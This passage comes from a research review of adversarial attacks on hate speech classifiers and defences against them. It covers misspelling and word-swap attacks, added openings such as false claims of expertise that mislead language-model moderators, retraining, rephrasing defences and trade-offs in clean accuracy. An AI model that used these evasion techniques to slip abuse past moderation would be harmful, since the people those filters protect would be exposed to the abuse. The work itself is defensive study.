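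They added two terms to the formula, one favouring words that appear more often in implicit than in explicit hate, and the other favouring sentences that resemble the examples in the prompt. They then scored each finished message by 1 minus the classifier's probability for "implicitly hateful", and sorted the messages into easy, medium and hard. They report that repeated retraining on hard messages substantially improved detection of implicit hate.

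The difficulty score is a flawed measure for moderation because it is also high when the classifier labels a message explicitly hateful, and a website would still catch such a message. The word list is also doubtful, since it rates "eggs", "shirt" and "paint" among the words most typical of implicit hate. There are so few implicit texts that a word can probably get a high rating by appearing in a handful of them by chance.

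### Two networks in competition

Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, also call their method adversarial, but they are referring to a generative adversarial network, in which one network writes texts, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The toxicity classifier is trained on the texts later and has no part in this competition. The method produces more toxic examples, but it is not a form of adversarial training because it does not select texts that the classifier gets wrong.

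ToxiGAN has a separate generator for each type of toxic text. A language model supplies only neutral texts, because models with safety training often refuse to write toxic ones or tone them down. In alternating passes, the generators learn to make their sentences less similar to the neutral texts and to make them pass for real toxic texts of the right type.

Li and colleagues kept half of the training data in four hate speech datasets and replaced the rest with artificial texts. The table shows F1 (0 to 100) on the toxic classes, averaged over the datasets.

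| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the real data only | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| With back-translated texts | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| With texts written by GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| With ToxiGAN texts | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| With the missing real texts restored | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN nearly made up for the missing texts, but it beat translating texts into German and back by only about one point. GPT-4o's texts, perhaps because they were too mild, helped RoBERTa slightly and BERT not at all. All the test texts were ordinary ones from the same datasets, so the experiment does not measure robustness to disguised abuse.

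### Labels, realism and variety

Toxic labels on machine-written statements are often wrong. People checked 8,960 ToxiGen statements and, of those labeled toxic, rated only 58% of the unsteered statements and 67% of the steered ones as toxic. They agreed with the harmless labels at least 90% of the time. If the sample is typical, about a quarter of ToxiGen's labels are wrong. By comparison, only 2.3% of the crowdworkers' sexism edits failed.

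A smaller check used the same prompts with and without steering, so it better tests the effect of steering. People rated 68% of the unsteered statements from toxic prompts as toxic, compared with 40% of the steered ones. Average toxicity fell from 3.75 to 2.97 on a five-point scale. ToxicTrap had the same problem with swapped words.

Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a classifier on the human ratings and released its predictions as alternative labels for the whole dataset. Human ratings also contain mistakes. Annotators gave a harmless rating to a message that thanked a misogynistic movement, probably because they didn't recognise the abbreviation of its name.

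There is less evidence on whether machine-written examples are realistic. Most annotators thought 90.5% of ToxiGen's test statements were written by humans, but every statement was machine-written, so someone who always answered "human" would have scored 100%. Other generators do worse. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), machine imitations of human attacks on a hate speech classifier included nonsensical sentences and phrases copied from other examples. Fluent text is also not always useful for training. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that texts from a language model were closer to correct Dutch than those from two other methods, but only the other two methods made the classifier fairer.

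The examples in the prompts limit the variety of the generated statements. GPT-3 wrote about 10,000 toxic statements for each group from no more than 50 examples, so it could easily miss forms of abuse that the examples did not contain. Steering seems to narrow the range further. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily, averaged 105 for unsteered statements and 24 for steered ones. The steered statements, which were meant to be harder for a classifier, were therefore more conventional in their wording.

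## Does training carry over to unseen attacks?

Most of the gains described so far come from tests where the training and test texts contained the same kinds of alteration. Kurita and colleagues, for instance, used the same rules and word list to misspell both sets of texts. People posting on a website choose their own alterations, which may differ from those in the training texts.

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier on comments with swapped letters, such as "ignroant". Four kinds of test would measure how far that training extends:

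- **The same attack on new texts.** The test comments also contain swapped letters, but the classifier has not seen these comments before.
- **A new attack from the same family.** The test comments have missing or repeated letters, as in "ignrant".
- **A new family of attacks.** The spelling is correct, but the comments contain replaced words, harmless padding or indirect wording.
- **Alterations by real users.** People altered the comments themselves, in whatever way they expected to work.

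Researchers often call a test attack "unseen" when it has a different name from the training attacks but makes similar edits, so each result depends on how much the training and test attacks have in common.

### Five attacks in training and a sixth in the test

Training on ToxicTrap's own examples reduced its success rate on tweets from 72.2% to 11.2%. Bespalov and colleagues also trained the same BERT classifier on examples from five other attack programs and none from ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap's success rate against that classifier was even lower, at 6.1%. The success rate of a ToxicTrap version that ranks words by deleting them instead of hiding them fell from 71.5% to 8.3%.

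The paper describes ToxicTrap as unseen in this experiment and suggests that it may share underlying patterns with the training attacks, but the appendix shows that they have nearly everything in common.

| Edit that ToxicTrap makes | Training attacks that make it too |
|---|---|
| Inserts or deletes a letter | TextBugger, DeepWordBug |
| Swaps neighbouring letters | TextBugger, DeepWordBug |
| Substitutes a look-alike character | TextBugger |
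| Replaces a word with one of its 20 nearest neighbours | Yoo and Qi's attack (the same 20), TextFooler (the nearest 50), TextBugger (the nearest 5) |

Every edit available to ToxicTrap was also available to at least one training attack. The adapted TextBugger by itself makes all four letter edits and draws its synonyms from the top of the list ToxicTrap uses. All six programs search greedily, starting with the most influential word. The experiment therefore tests a new combination of edits that were already available in training, which is closer to testing the same attack on new texts than to testing a new family of attacks.

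This overlap also helps explain why examples from five other attacks protected the classifier better than ToxicTrap's own examples did. The classifier saw the same kinds of edit in more examples and under looser limits. Bespalov and colleagues describe a stricter design, leaving out one attack at a time and training on the rest, but give no figures for it. They also report multi-attack training only for tweets, where training on a single attack had already worked well, and not for the Jigsaw comments, where it had not.

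Another weakness of the 6.1% figure is that ToxicTrap attacks only toxic tweets that the classifier still flags. After retraining, the classifier's average recall across the harmless, offensive and hateful classes fell from 0.710 to 0.641, a loss of about 21 percentage points summed over the three. If all of that loss fell on the hateful class, the retrained classifier would misclassify about 30 more of the 145 hateful test tweets.

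The paper gives only the average, and the interpretation depends on which class's score fell. If the classifier misses more toxic tweets, the ones it still flags are probably the most obvious, and attacks on those are more likely to fail. If it flags more harmless tweets, it has become more likely to label any tweet toxic, which also makes it harder to push a toxic tweet into the harmless class. AUC hardly changed (0.935 to 0.932), so the classifier still ranked the tweets about as well as before. A shift in its decision boundary would fit all of these figures and could explain part of the apparent robustness.

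### Training on one alteration and testing on eight others

Kang and colleagues trained nine BERT classifiers, each on 2,584 texts with a single kind of alteration, and tested every classifier on all nine kinds. Half of each test set was toxic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Seven of the alterations change the words themselves: inserted symbols, repeated letters, swapped letters, deleted letters, look-alike characters, asterisks and abbreviations. The other two add an opening to the text, either random harmless words or a claim to be an expert. The table gives the average accuracy for each group.

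| Training | Same alteration | Other alterations in the family | Other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way of changing words | 83% | 66% | 50% |
| One kind of added opening | 92% | 91% | 56% |

Training carried over almost completely from one kind of added opening to the other. Training on one kind of word alteration carried over only partly to other kinds, and it did not help against added openings.

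The averages combine very different results. A classifier trained on deleted letters reached 81% on swapped letters and 80% on inserted symbols. One trained on swapped letters reached 80% on deleted letters but only 52% on inserted symbols. Training on repeated letters did not carry over to any of the eight other alterations, where accuracy was between 50% and 51%. How similar two alterations look to a person is thus a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other, and a developer would have to test each pair.

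These results probably make the problem look worse than it is in practice. Each classifier trained on a small set of altered texts and no ordinary ones, whereas a developer would normally add altered texts to a large ordinary dataset. The public classifier detoxify, which had no such training, correctly classified 76% of the texts with random openings, far more than the classifiers trained on altered words. On the seven alterations to words it averaged 60%, only 6 points below what the specialised classifiers achieved on alterations they had not seen. Kang and colleagues also kept only altered texts that had fooled a detector, so every classifier was tested on unusually hard examples.

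A single classifier trained on all nine alterations averaged 86%, slightly better than the 85% average of nine classifiers each trained and tested on a single alteration. One model can evidently handle many alterations if its training set contains them all.

### Learning new disguises without forgetting old ones

New ways of disguising hate speech appear over time, so developers cannot collect them all in advance. They could retrain the classifier on each new one, but a neural network trained on new material often loses what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

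Kang and colleagues measured this by training one BERT classifier on the nine alterations in sequence, ending with the two kinds of added opening. The finished classifier was 92% accurate on both openings but averaged 58% on the seven earlier alterations. Its accuracy on inserted symbols, the first alteration it had learned, had dropped to 54%.

Their remedy, DynDetect, stores some texts from each earlier stage and replays them during later ones. It also penalises changes in how the model represents the stored texts:

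> loss = classification loss − log( f_old · f_new )

Here f_old is the model's internal representation of a stored text before the current stage, f_new is the model's current representation of the same text, and the dot product measures how similar they are. If both representations have length 1 and their dot product is 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If the dot product drops to 0.5, the penalty rises to 0.69.

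DynDetect averaged 83% over all nine alterations after the last stage, compared with 66% for plain sequential training and 86% for training on everything at once. It did about as well in three other orders. Removing the penalty, but presumably keeping the stored texts, lowered the average over the four orders from 82.9% to 80.5%, so replaying old texts seems to account for most of the benefit. The method did not prevent all forgetting. The classifier learned swapped letters in the third stage and labelled one comment containing "tsupid" correctly from then through the seventh stage, but got it wrong after the eighth.

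Kang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a detector robust to changing alterations, but the final test contained only alterations the classifier had already trained on. DynDetect makes it easier to respond to a new alteration once somebody has noticed it and labelled examples. Until then, the classifier remains as vulnerable to it as before.

### Misspellings that people have posted

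Training on real misspellings might carry over better than training on rule-generated ones, because future users will probably reuse many of the real ones. *Perturbations in the Wild* tested this with two separate collections of online text, one for the attacker and one for the defender.

The attacker's collection contained 18.3 million texts, including tweets, Reddit comments and lists of bad words. To find misspellings in it, the researchers gave every word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first letters, drops the later vowels, turns the remaining consonants into digits and treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble. "Stupid" and "stuupid" get the same code, and so do "morons" and "mor0ns". The attack program works through a toxic text much as ToxicTrap does, but it replaces words only with spellings that have the same code and differ by at most one character.

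The defender collected misspellings in the same way from 34 million comments on news sites, then trained BERT on equal numbers of ordinary and altered texts. The table gives the attack success rate on three datasets. "Mixed" means the program could also use TextBugger's machine-made edits.

| Classifier | Real misspellings: toxic comments | Davidson tweets | Wikipedia attacks | Mixed: toxic comments | Wikipedia attacks |
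|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 82% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| BERT trained on real misspellings | 41% | 30% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Classifier that reads only sound codes | 14% | 2% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

Training roughly halved the success rate of an attack that used real misspellings from other sources. Cleaning the text first worked less well. The attack still succeeded on 60% to 65% of texts after three clean-up programs, including a spelling corrector, were used together.

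The attacker's misspellings were only partly new to the classifier, though. The paper reports that 55.7% of the altered offensive words its program produced also occurred in a set of 34 million news comments. The defender apparently used the same set, so the classifier could have trained on those misspellings.

Once the attacker could also use TextBugger's edits, most of the protection disappeared. Both attacks misspell words, so this is a new attack from the same family. The classifier that reads sound codes is an extreme case. It resisted real misspellings, but this was almost guaranteed because the attacker chose only spellings with the same code as the original word. When the attacker could also change the sound, the classifier was at least as vulnerable as ordinary BERT.

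The researchers also replaced random words in 200 toxic comments with real misspellings, without searching for the most damaging ones. Perspective's score fell from 0.95 on the original comments to 0.90 with a quarter of the words altered and 0.82 with half altered, while the retrained BERT's score stayed about the same. The researchers call these scores precision, but since every comment was toxic, they are probably the share of comments each classifier detected.

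In all these tests the misspellings were real, but a program decided where to put them. People who want to evade a filter also choose which words to alter, how many, and whether to rewrite the sentence instead. Datasets that preserve these choices are small. NoisyHate, a 2023 collection of human-written alterations that Kang and colleagues list alongside their own dataset, contains about 1,340 texts.

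### Does adversarial writing help with spelling?

The German project offers evidence on whether training aimed at errors of meaning carries over to altered spelling. Goldzycher and colleagues collected new, translated and edited texts mainly to correct errors of meaning. They then tested the classifier on HateCheck, which also contains hateful texts with five kinds of altered spelling.

The table shows accuracy on those five tests before training on the new data and the change in percentage points afterwards. The four middle columns come from the experiment that added 800 texts from one round at a time, and are ordered by the share of hateful texts in the round. The last column shows the effect of the full training set of 7,701 texts.

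| Altered spelling | Before | Translation (74% hateful) | Free writing (46%) | Edits (39%) | News (1.5%) | Full set (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces between letters | 47.7% | +40.0 | −15.5 | −18.7 | −20.0 | +22.6 |
| Swapped letters | 96.4% | +3.6 | −9.3 | −16.4 | −19.3 | −14.3 |
| Missing letters | 90.7% | +7.1 | −2.9 | −5.7 | −8.6 | +3.6 |
| Missing spaces between words | 88.4% | +7.1 | −1.3 | −3.2 | −9.0 | +3.9 |
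| Numbers or symbols for letters | 89.7% | +7.1 | −12.3 | −9.0 | −15.5 | +3.2 |

Training on the full set produced a large gain on spaced-out letters, a large loss on swapped letters and small gains on the other three tests. If the classifier had learned to handle altered spelling in general, scores should have risen on all five.

The 800-text samples suggest another explanation, that the added data may make the classifier flag more text as hateful. In four of the five tests, the effects line up exactly with the share of hateful texts in the added data, from the largest gain with the translations to the largest loss with the newspaper sentences. All of the test texts are hateful, so a classifier that flags more of everything will do better on them whether or not it recognizes the altered spelling. The translations also raised accuracy by 17 points on hate phrased as a negated positive statement,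 which doesn't involve altered spelling.

The share of hateful texts cannot explain every result. A mixed sample of 800 texts from all four rounds had about the same share as the full set, yet it lowered accuracy on spaced-out letters by 2.6 points, while the full set raised it by 22.6. Something in the larger set must have helped with spacing, perhaps the translations of English texts that annotators had written to test spaced-out words. The balance of labels also doesn't explain why the same classifier improved on spacing but got worse on swapped letters, where the loss was the largest on any test of hateful text in the suite. The classifier may have learned to treat garbled text as harmless, though nobody has tested this. The researchers had labelled meaningless fragments as harmless, and swapped letters can make a sentence look like one of those fragments.

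Training a classifier on texts written to trick it through their meaning is no substitute for training it on altered spelling. If its score on one spelling test rises after such training, it may just have become more likely to flag any text. Detecting this would require comparable harmless texts with altered spelling, which HateCheck's spelling tests don't include.

### Adversarial writing and text from other sources

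Two studies, neither about hate speech, seem to disagree about whether training on adversarially written examples helps a model handle text from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on one round of adversarial writing usually did worse on twelve outside datasets than models trained on ordinary writing. Wallace and colleagues found that after twenty rounds, the adversarially trained models did better on statements written by experts.

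The number of rounds may explain much of the disagreement. Early attacks tend to exploit the peculiarities of one model, while a long series of attacks has to cover more of the task. The tests also differed in difficulty, since the twelve outside datasets bring new subjects and styles of question. Wallace and colleagues built their training data from only ten paragraphs, so their result may not extend to other material.

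The hate speech projects ran only three or four rounds, and in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, models trained on ordinary data still did better after four rounds than those trained on adversarial data. That may be why the later English models did no better than the first on the Reddit posts that Di Bonaventura and colleagues used.

### Rephrasing the text before classifying it

Chai and colleagues designed a detector around two features all attacks share: the altered text keeps its meaning, and the classifier would have recognised the original. This design doesn't depend on including every attack in the training data. A language model rephrases each incoming text several times, and the detector averages the scores of all the versions. An attacker may find one wording that fools a classifier, but is unlikely to control how the language model rewrites it.

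The researchers derive a lower limit on the probability that the averaged decision is correct:

> P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ( (N + 1) × δ² )

N is the number of rephrasings, σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. Suppose a toxic text has an expected score of 0.7, the threshold is 0.5 and σ is 0.3. With no rephrasings, the limit is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. With nine rephrasings, the text is classified correctly at least 77.5% of the time.

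The formula assumes that errors on different versions are independent and that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold. Both assumptions are reasonable for a misspelled insult, which the language model will probably restore to normal spelling. They are doubtful for indirect hate, because a classifier that has not learned a stereotype will miss it in all ten wordings, and averaging the scores does not remove an error they all share.

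Chai and colleagues tested the method on rumours, hate speech and extremist posts. The figures below are the success rates of four attacks against one BERT classifier on the rumour test set, which had 643 texts (the hate speech test set had only 100).

| Defence | Altered letters | Synonyms | Rewriting by a language model | Several levels at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
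| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Rephrasing and averaging | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |

Adversarial training lowered the success rates by only 4 to 12 points. Rephrasing lowered them far more for all four attacks, although its effect compared with no defence was smallest against an attack that also rewrites the text with a language model.

The complete detector combines rephrasing with five classifiers, a network that weights their scores, and adversarial training of the classifiers and the network. To see how it handled a new attack, the researchers trained it on the first three attacks in the table and tested it on the fourth.

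| Version of the detector | Success of known attacks | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Without adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| With BERT as the only classifier | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| With RoBERTa as the only classifier | 14.8% | 26.2% |

The new attack succeeded about twice as often as the known ones against a single classifier, but the difference almost disappeared with five. Different classifiers presumably fail on different texts, so an alteration that fools one of them rarely fools the majority. Adversarial training helped by 3 to 4 points against both the new attack and the known ones, but using several classifiers helped much more.

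Here too, the attack was new mainly in how it chose and combined its edits. It uses a tool for explaining classifiers' decisions to find the most influential parts of a text, then alters them at different levels. The training attacks had already covered letters, words and whole sentences. All versions of the model apparently faced the same prepared set of altered texts, which is easier to withstand than a fresh attack on the finished model. The detector also takes a lot of computation to run, because a language model has to rewrite every post and five classifiers have to score every version of it.

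### Language models as moderators

A general language model can classify a post from an instruction, without training on hate speech datasets. Its training data includes a lot of misspelled and informal text, which might make it less dependent on the attacks that a developer thought to include. Kang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT and Llama 3, an open model from Meta, whether texts were toxic before and after the nine alterations. The table gives accuracy on those texts, with three specialised systems for comparison.

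| System | Unaltered, average | Altered, average | Look-alike characters | Claim to be an expert | Random opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 83% | 61% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Llama 3 | 85% | 40% | 43% | 51% | 50% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84% | 63% | 51% | 84% | 81% |
| Perspective | 87% | 65% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| detoxify | 89% | 63% | 57% | 72% | 76% |

ChatGPT lost about as much accuracy as the specialised systems overall, but on different texts. It coped best with look-alike characters, which left OpenAI's own moderation service no better than chance. An irrelevant opening hardly affected the moderation service, but left ChatGPT and Llama 3 little or no better than chance. A model that follows instructions may change its judgement of a text in response to a claim of expertise, whereas a specialised classifier has learned only to score the text. Such openings are much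 less useful to attackers against ordinary classifiers than against language models.

Llama 3's average of 40% is worse than guessing. This could be because Kang and colleagues kept only texts that had fooled a detector. The model might also have refused to answer some questions, although they do not say how they would have scored a refusal.

Goldzycher and colleagues tested language models on hate speech that annotators had disguised through its meaning. On their German test set, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.790 without examples, compared with 0.695 for OpenAI's moderation service. A German version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scored 0.305 without examples and 0.463 with five, while the 70-billion version scored 0.591 and 0.762. The test texts had been chosen or written against a different classifier, so these scores measure how well the models resist attacks designed for another model.

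On this test, the specialised services also had trouble mainly with disguise, while the hardest texts for the language models were ones that discussed hate without expressing it. Perspective and the moderation service got the same 315 texts wrong, mostly by missing hate, and many of those texts referred to a group by an altered spelling or an invented name. Only 30 texts were misclassified by every language model both with and without examples. All 30 were harmless, and many opposed hate or reported hate crimes.

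These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol do well on the English adversarial texts without any training on them. Vulnerability to new attacks seems more persistent. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of hate campaigns run with language models. They found that these campaigns still evade detectors and that OpenAI's newer moderation model is only slightly more robust than its predecessor.

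## What robustness costs on ordinary text

Dinan and colleagues trained their first classifier on Wikipedia comments, then retrained it with added messages from three rounds of attacks. On the ordinary comments in the original Wikipedia test set, F1 for the offensive class fell from 83.4 to 78.0. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, so the retrained classifier caught slightly more offensive comments, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4% because it also flagged far more harmless ones.

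Most of the loss in F1 came with the adversarial messages, which people wrote to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 on the Wikipedia test after adding either these messages or chat messages that people wrote with no classifier to fool.

| Offensive messages added | Ordinary messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| 1,000 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| 2,000 | 81.1 | 78.9 |
| 3,000 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

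Adding the first thousand messages, whether ordinary or adversarial, lowered the score by two or three points, probably because chat differs from Wikipedia comments. After that, adding more ordinary messages reversed part of the loss, while adding more adversarial ones increased it. Changes of about a point could be due to chance, but the final gap of four points is less likely to be.

### Counting the false flags

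If 1,000 of 10,000 messages are offensive, roughly the proportion in the Wikipedia test, the original classifier catches 815 of them and wrongly flags about 141 harmless messages. The retrained classifier catches 861 and wrongly flags about 346. That is four or five more false flags for each additional offensive message caught.

Offensive messages are usually rarer than that. Wulczyn and colleagues found that about 1% of Wikipedia comments were attacks. If both classifiers keep the same error rates, the numbers per 10,000 messages become:

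| | Offensive messages caught, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82 | 155 | 35% |
| Retrained classifier | 86 | 380 | 18% |

Each additional catch now costs about 50 false flags, and moderators who check every flag have to read 466 messages instead of 237.

This calculation leaves out the disguised messages that the retraining was meant to catch. Suppose half of the 100 offensive messages resemble the adversarial ones, of which the retrained classifier caught 65% and the original none. The retrained classifier then catches about 35 more messages, with six or seven additional false flags for each. This estimate somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because the researchers kept only messages that had fooled the original classifier. Still, the retrained classifier could be a good choice for a site under constant attack, even if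 it would be a poor one for a site with little disguised abuse.

### Changes in clean performance across studies

The table collects results on ordinary text from the experiments described so far. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and higher is better except in the last row.

| Study | Training texts or method | Ordinary test texts | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | Misspelled and padded by rules | Wikipedia comments | F1 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
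| Lee and colleagues | Altered by rules, replacing the ordinary texts | Korean sentences | F1 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| Bespalov and colleagues | Examples from one attack | Tweets | F1, average of classes | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Bespalov and colleagues | Examples from five attacks | Tweets | F1, average of classes | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, DistilBERT | Toxic attack examples | Jigsaw comments | F1, average of classes | 81.4 | 80.4 |
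| Zhu and colleagues, DistilBERT | Toxic and harmless attack examples | Jigsaw comments | F1, average of classes | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, RoBERTa | Attack examples | Jigsaw comments | Accuracy | 94.5 | 83.6 |
| *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, RoBERTa | Attack examples | ToxiGen statements | Accuracy | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, RoBERTa | Gradient training | Jigsaw comments | Accuracy | 94.5 | 94.9 |
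| Dinan and colleagues | Three rounds of human attacks | Wikipedia comments | F1 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Provocative chatbot conversations | Ordinary chat messages | F1 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Three rounds with emoji | Texts from the earlier English rounds | F1 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | Four rounds in German | German tweets and news comments | F1, average of classes | – | Slightly lower |
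| Sen and colleagues, BERT | Label-changing edits | Tweets, for sexism | Miss rate plus false alarm rate | 80 | 70 |

Six of the fourteen results show no loss, so training for robustness does not always make a classifier worse on ordinary text. In five of those six, the training altered harmless texts as well as hateful ones. Several of the methods that lowered the score did this too, so altering harmless texts is not enough to prevent a loss.

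The size of a loss depends heavily on the metric. Dinan and colleagues report a loss of 5.4 points in F1 on offensive comments, but F1 weighted by class frequency fell only from 96.7 to 95.4, because nine tenths of the comments are harmless and both classifiers label most of those correctly. A simple average of the two classes would have fallen by about three points.

Accuracy also changes with the test set. The undefended BERT classifier in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* was 95% accurate when 8% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, their natural proportion, and 78% accurate when half were toxic. So the difference between two rows of the table means little.

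### Why the scores fall

A fall in clean performance can have several causes. Some are mistakes in the training procedure that a developer can correct.

Adversarial examples often raise the share of toxic texts in the training data, and a classifier trained on more toxic texts tends to flag more texts of every kind. To check for this, developers can add the same examples together with enough harmless text to restore the original share. Dinan and colleagues kept offensive texts at about a tenth of the data, so a change in share does not explain their loss. Such a change may explain the small loss in German, where Goldzycher and colleagues report that performance on tweets and news comments dropped after they added the translated texts, 74% of which were hateful.

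The examples that Zhu and colleagues added raised the toxic share of the training data from about 5% to 16%. When they also added altered harmless texts, the toxic share was still about 14%, yet DistilBERT's clean F1 recovered completely. The balance of labels among the altered texts seems to have mattered more than the overall balance. This could also help explain the loss on Wikipedia comments, because the safe messages that Dinan and colleagues added were all friendly chats.

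An unsuitable threshold can lower F1 even if the classifier ranks texts as well as before. Dinan and colleagues set each retrained classifier's threshold to maximise F1 on newly collected messages, not on Wikipedia comments. Many of the adversarial messages look mild, so catching them may have required a low threshold. On Wikipedia comments, the miss rate fell from 18.5% to 13.9% while the false alarm rate rose from about 1.6% to 3.8%, as a lower threshold would cause. Confirming this explanation would require an AUC, which isn't available.

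The best check is to compare the classifiers after resetting each one's threshold on ordinary validation text. Measures that need no threshold, such as AUC, can also help. The classifier that Bespalov and colleagues trained on five attacks lost 4.5 points of F1 on tweets but almost no AUC. Its average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) fell only from 0.786 to 0.778, which is further evidence that the decision boundary had moved.

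AUC can also hide a drop in performance when toxic texts are rare. If the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rises from 1.6% to 3.8%, false flags more than double but AUC hardly changes. Average precision is more sensitive to such changes. When Bespalov and colleagues trained their toxic-or-benign Jigsaw classifier on a single attack, F1 and AUC stayed at 0.823 and 0.971, but average precision fell slightly, from 0.749 to 0.733.

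Wrong labels can also lower clean performance. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training on equal numbers of checked and unchecked examples. Using checked examples prevented about half of DistilBERT's loss of clean F1 but little of detoxify's. The checks also filtered out ungrammatical and unnatural texts, so better labels may account for only part of the improvement.

Kurita and colleagues suspected overfitting to the noise. Developers can test for this by training one classifier on a fixed set of altered copies and another on the same number of copies, altered afresh in each pass through the data. If the second does better on ordinary text, memorisation was part of the problem.

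The two aims can also conflict, because some clues are useful on ordinary text but easy for an attacker to fake. Suppose the word "love" appears in 30% of harmless comments and 10% of toxic ones, so its presence suggests that a comment is harmless. If attackers add it to 22% of the toxic comments that lack it, the word becomes about as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones and no longer helps the classifier distinguish them. A classifier that learns to ignore the word resists the attack but does slightly worse when nobody is attacking.

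To show that such a conflict caused a loss, a single experiment would have to rule out the other explanations. It would need correct labels, an unchanged share of toxic texts, freshly altered examples and a threshold set on ordinary text, and clean performance would still have to fall as robustness rose. None of the experiments in the table meets all these conditions. The conflict is also not severe in every case, since training on ToxicTrap's examples made the tweet classifier much harder to fool with no loss of clean F1.

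### Choosing how much adversarial text to add

The mixing ratio is the amount of clean training text relative to adversarial text. Too little adversarial text may leave the classifier easy to fool, while too much may make it less accurate on ordinary text.

There is little reliable evidence on the best ratio of adversarial to ordinary training texts for hate speech classifiers. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, made 10% of the training texts adversarial and concluded that this reduced accuracy on ordinary text but improved robustness. Their figures are doubtful, however, because they contain patterns that separate measurements would almost never produce. In one set of results, the accuracies of two BERT models of different sizes differ by exactly 2.05 points in all six comparisons, and a GPT-2 model's accuracies are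 identical with and without adversarial training.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) compare five ratios directly in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*. They trained ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter language model, to find answers in a passage. The adversarial passages contained an extra, misleading sentence. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered exactly right.

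| Clean : adversarial | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 78.2 | 54.0 |
| 90 : 10 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| 80 : 20 | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| 70 : 30 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| 60 : 40 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| 50 : 50 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

With more than 20% adversarial questions, the model did worse on both ordinary and adversarial questions than before the training, so it failed to learn in general rather than trading one ability for the other. A version with 110 million parameters, trained on 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial questions, improved from 85.5 to 90.0 on ordinary questions and from 68.9 to 88.4 on adversarial ones. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the small model lacked the capacity to learn both tasks, and they recommend the 80/20 mix.

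The experiment doesn't strongly support that ratio. The small model lost 14.6 points on ordinary questions at 90:10 and less than one more point at 80:20, so much of the loss could have come from the additional round of training itself. A model given the same additional training on clean questions alone would show whether it did, but the comparison doesn't include one. The adversarial set was also small, so a higher adversarial share probably meant fewer clean questions.

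The larger model's gain on ordinary questions needs checking too. The researchers tested the model on SQuAD, and one of its training sets contained 10,570 ordinary questions, the same number as SQuAD's development set. If these were the same questions, the model was trained on the test questions and their answers.

A ratio that works for one dataset can lower clean accuracy on another. The three-to-one ratio in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* did so on Jigsaw comments but not on ToxiGen.

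The overall ratio of ordinary to adversarial examples can also hide a much more extreme one within a class. Zhu and colleagues had more than seven ordinary comments for every adversarial example, but all 197,734 of the filtered adversarial examples were toxic, while only about 71,000 of the ordinary comments were. An attack program had therefore produced nearly three quarters of the toxic texts in training. Calculating the ratio separately for toxic and harmless texts would reveal this kind of imbalance.

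Developers can choose the ratio by testing several on validation texts, as long as these include ordinary ones. Dinan and colleagues tuned the weight of the new messages on the messages they had collected, so their tuning did not account for performance on Wikipedia comments. Kirk and colleagues did consider performance on earlier texts when they chose each new model, and their F1 on those texts fell by only 0.3 points.

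### Repeating scarce examples

Upsampling means repeating scarce training texts so that they have more influence. It is an easy way to correct an imbalance, but it adds no new wording, and the classifier may memorise the repeated texts.

Zhu and colleagues had only 1,510 altered harmless comments and 197,734 toxic examples, so they needed about 130 copies of each harmless comment to balance the two. They also trained classifiers on single copies to separate the effect of the new texts from the effect of repeating them. In the table, "false alarms" are altered harmless texts that the classifier flagged, and "missed" are altered toxic texts that it did not flag.

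| Altered harmless comments | DistilBERT: clean F1 | False alarms | Missed | detoxify: clean F1 | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 75.1% | 14.6% | 82.8 | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| One copy of each | 81.9 | 65.5% | 12.7% | 83.0 | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| About 130 copies of each | 82.0 | 53.0% | 16.3% | 82.4 | 4.0% | 22.9% |

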